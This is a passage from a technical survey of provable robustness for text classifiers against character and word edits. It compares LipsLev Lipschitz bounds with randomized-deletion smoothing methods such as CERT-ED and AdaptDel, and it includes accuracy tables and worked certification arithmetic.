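The table shows accuracy without edits and under every allowed edit. LipsLev can use several measures of vector length, and each row uses the one that gave the highest proved accuracy for one edit.

| Collection | No edits | One edit, exhaustive | One edit, intervals | One edit, LipsLev | Two edits, LipsLev |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG-News | 74.80% | 62.07% | 29.10% | 38.80% | 13.93% |
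| SST-2 | 69.69% | 45.22% | 19.00% | 18.69% | 1.83% |
| Fake-News | 98.00% | 92.00% | 91.33% | 91.33% | 75.33% |
| IMDB film reviews | 74.57% | 67.43% | 61.50% | 31.37% | 5.90% |

LipsLev does not certify 61.20% of AG-News stories for one edit, and the exhaustive check shows why. The network mislabels 25.20% of all stories without any edit, and a single edit can make it mislabel another 12.73%. The remaining 23.27% are safe, but LipsLev cannot prove it. For two edits, the exact share of safe stories is unknown, but it lies between the 13.93% proved safe and the 46.47% that survived an attack.

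Intervals do better than LipsLev on IMDB, even though these networks were trained for LipsLev. On another SST-2 network, intervals proved 33.94% and LipsLev only 14.68%. On Fake-News, LipsLev is almost exact for one edit, but that result covers only 50 articles. In a test with 1,000 articles, LipsLev proved 75.97% for two edits and 4.27% for ten.

LipsLev runs the network once per text, which takes less than 0.02 seconds in every test. Abad Rocamora and colleagues report times that make it about 900 to 165,000 times faster than the alternatives, or three to five orders of magnitude, although they describe the advantage as four to seven. On the AG-News network in the table, it is about 3,000 times faster than the exhaustive check.

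Longer texts are easier to certify. On AG-News, the stories that LipsLev certified for one edit averaged 259 characters, compared with 228 for the rest. This may be partly because the network adds up evidence over all positions, so a long text can build up a larger margin while the limit per edit stays the same. The exhaustive check shows a similar difference, so longer texts are in fact more robust as well as easier to certify.

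#### Restriction to convolutional networks

The proof covers only convolutional classifiers of this form, and the main experiments use a single convolutional layer. Adding layers lowered both ordinary and verified accuracy. Even without edits, the accuracy of 74.80% on AG-News is low compared with the 87.18% that Huang and colleagues cite for an earlier character-level network.

Three obstacles prevent a direct extension to transformers, the architecture behind current language models. Tokenizers merge characters into larger pieces, and nobody has a Lipschitz constant for that step. Transformers that read single characters perform poorly on some classification tasks. Attention has no finite Lipschitz constant over all inputs, so researchers would have to modify it or compute a separate bound around each text.

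### Voting on thinned texts

Random deletion works with any classifier, including a transformer with a tokenizer. A program makes many copies of a text, deletes each word from each copy with a fixed probability p, classifies what remains and takes the most common answer. This is a form of randomized smoothing, which replaces a classifier with a vote over randomly altered inputs. *CERT-ED* (Zhuoqun Huang, Marchant and colleagues, 2024) uses it to certify text classifiers with any number of classes. Po-Sen Huang, who led the work on intervals, is a different researcher.

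Suppose an adversary replaces r words, and we delete each word independently with probability p, at the same positions in the original and altered texts. With probability p^r, the deletions remove all r replaced words, leaving identical texts that the classifier labels the same way. The labels can differ only in the remaining cases, so the probability of the original label falls by at most 1 − p^r.

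Suppose that the classifier gives the right label to 99% of thinned copies and that p = 0.9. The label is certain to win the vote if its probability stays above one half, which requires

0.99 − (1 − 0.9^r) > 0.5, or 0.9^r > 0.51.

| Replaced words | Probability that all are deleted | Guaranteed probability of the right label |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.900 | 0.890 |
| 3 | 0.729 | 0.719 |
| 6 | 0.531 | 0.521 |
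| 7 | 0.478 | 0.468 |

The certified radius is therefore 6. The theorem in *CERT-ED* gives the same result. It sets the radius to

log_p(½(2 + μ₂ − μ₁)), rounded down,

where μ₁ is a lower bound on the probability of the winning label and μ₂ is an upper bound on that of the runner-up. With μ₁ = 0.99 and μ₂ = 0.01, the expression in brackets is 0.51 and its logarithm to base 0.9 is 6.39.

#### Inserted and removed words

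The theorem also covers insertions and deletions by the adversary. If the adversary inserts six words, the random deletions remove all of them with probability 0.531. The remaining text is then the original with some of its words deleted, so the right label has a probability of at least 0.531 × 0.99, or 0.526.

Removing words weakens the guarantee much less. If an adversary removes six words, random deletion removes the same six from the original with probability 0.531, which leaves a thinned copy of the shortened text. If the classifier mislabelled more than 1.9% of those copies, its error rate on copies of the original would exceed 1%. The right label therefore has a probability of at least 0.981. If the adversary could only remove words, the certificate would cover 37 removals. Replacement is the worst case, so it determines the radius when all three kinds of edit are allowed.

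#### Words and characters

The experiments in *CERT-ED* count edits to whole words, separated by spaces. The theorem would also apply to characters if the program deleted characters instead of words.

A word-level certificate still gives some protection against character edits. Changing any number of letters within a word counts as one word replacement. Adding a space can split a word in two, which counts as a replacement and an insertion, and removing a space can merge two words, which counts as a replacement and a deletion. A single character edit therefore causes at most two word edits. A radius of six word edits covers any three character edits, or any six that don't add or remove spaces.

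#### Sampling error

The program cannot try every pattern of deletions, so it estimates the probabilities from copies of the text with random deletions. Huang and colleagues use 1,000 copies to choose the label and 4,000 to compute the radius, with 95% confidence. The radius stated for each text may therefore have up to a 5% chance of being wrong, which means that up to 50 of every 1,000 certificates could be wrong on average.

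Requiring greater confidence doesn't always make the radius much smaller. If 3,960 of 4,000 copies get the right label, the lower bound on the probability of that label is about 0.987 at 95% confidence and about 0.985 at 99.9% confidence. Both bounds give a radius of 6.

#### Accuracy and certified radius

Huang and colleagues used RoBERTa, a later relative of BERT, and trained it further on texts with some words deleted. The table shows its accuracy and median certified radius in words at two deletion rates. LUN and SatNews are datasets for detecting unreliable news.

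| Collection (average words) | Accuracy, no deletion | Accuracy, 90% deleted | Median radius, 90% deleted | Accuracy, 99% deleted | Median radius, 99% deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG-News (38) | 94.84% | 91.72% | 3 | 25.05% | 0 |
| IMDB (231) | 93.47% | 88.26% | 2 | 68.02% | 6 |
| Spam-assassin (228) | 98.02% | 97.81% | 6 | 84.19% | 25 |
| LUN (270) | 99.16% | 98.28% | 6 | 86.89% | 19 |
| SatNews (385) | 94.22% | 93.18% | 5 | 85.81% | 16 |

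At 90% deletion, each copy of an AG-News story keeps about four words, and the vote is still correct for more than nine in ten stories. At 99%, most copies are empty and accuracy falls to chance. At 90%, film reviews have smaller radii than the other long texts, possibly because a word such as "not" can reverse the opinion.

The deletion rate p also limits the number of edits r that can be certified, because p^r must stay above one half even if every copy gets the same label. The limit is 6 edits at a 90% deletion rate and 68 at 99%. The medians of 6 for spam and LUN are therefore the highest possible at 90%.

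These results compare well with LipsLev's. At 80% deletion, accuracy on AG-News is 93.33% and the median radius is 2. At least half of the stories have a radius of 2 or more and 6.67% are mislabelled, so at least 43% are correctly labelled and certified against any single character edit. LipsLev certifies 38.80%, though its proofs do not depend on sampling. Deletion also certifies at least 43% against two character edits that do not affect spaces, while LipsLev certifies 13.93% against any two character edits.

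The vote also reduces the damage from an actual attack. DeepWordBug, which alters characters inside important words, reduced ordinary RoBERTa's accuracy on AG-News from 94.5% to 43.5%. With the vote at 90% deletion, accuracy fell from 92.0% to 56.9%. The attack can still succeed on texts whose certified radius is too small to cover its edits.

#### Deleting characters

Abad Rocamora and colleagues tested random deletion on their character-level networks, with a deletion rate of 90%. On the AG-News network from the earlier table, accuracy fell from 74.80% to 48.20%, and verified accuracy for one edit was 4.60%, compared with 38.80% for LipsLev. On SST-2, where accuracy was lower, random deletion reached a verified accuracy of 21.10%, compared with 18.69% for LipsLev. Random deletion took between about half a second and just over two seconds per text.

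Deleting characters probably harms a network more than deleting words, because scattered letters carry less meaning than a few complete words. The test also seems to have used networks trained without random deletions, and Huang and colleagues found that training with such deletions improves performance. On IMDB, which has only two labels, one network's accuracy after smoothing was 6.90%. That is far below chance, so the vote may have given nearly every review the same label in a sample where the other label was more common. These results do not show how well a network trained for character deletion would do.

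#### Deletion rates that depend on length

A long text can lose a larger share of its words than a short one and still be recognisable, so *AdaptDel* (Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues, 2025) lets the deletion rate depend on the length. An insertion can then change the rate, so the argument above no longer applies directly. The paper instead bounds the result for the worst classifier that could have produced the observed vote.

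They report that the median number of texts covered by a certificate is up to 30 orders of magnitude higher than with earlier methods. This count grows quickly with the certified radius. In the LUN results of *CERT-ED*, each additional word edit multiplies it by roughly a million. At that rate, 30 orders of magnitude correspond to about five more edits.

#### A bound for large language models

*Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (2025) applies smoothing to the detection of harmful requests and certifies how many substitutions the detection withstands. The substitutions are of characters for one of its three methods and of tokens for the other two. It uses one million random copies of each request and a 99% confidence bound.

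### Safe regions without sentences

Some verifiers limit how far the adversary can move the vectors that represent a text, instead of how many characters can change. Such a proof can be correct and still cover no edits. In the small network above, a, b and c have the values 0.5, 0 and −0.5. If each number in "aaaaaa" may move by up to 0.2, the region contains no other six-letter text. If each may move by up to 0.5, the region contains all 64 six-letter texts made of a and b, including "bbbbbb", in which every letter has changed. No limit on the movement covers exactly the texts with one or two substitutions.

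Text-CRS, an earlier smoothing method, guarantees robustness to limited movement of word vectors and limited reordering of words. In *CERT-ED*, Huang and colleagues converted these guarantees into numbers of word edits and got a radius of 0 for every text longer than two words. *AdaptDel* likewise notes that such certificates typically fail to cover edits of any size.

A verifier can avoid the problem by converting the variants that an adversary could write into vectors, enclosing them in a region and trying to prove the whole region safe. If the list of variants is incomplete, researchers can check how many unlisted variants also fall inside the region. The interval method for substitutions works this way, because its region contains every allowed variant by construction. LipsLev and random deletion state their guarantees in terms of edits, so they do not have this problem.

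A region built from sentences also contains many points that represent no sentence. If the network misclassifies one of those points, the proof fails, even though no adversary could type text that produces it.
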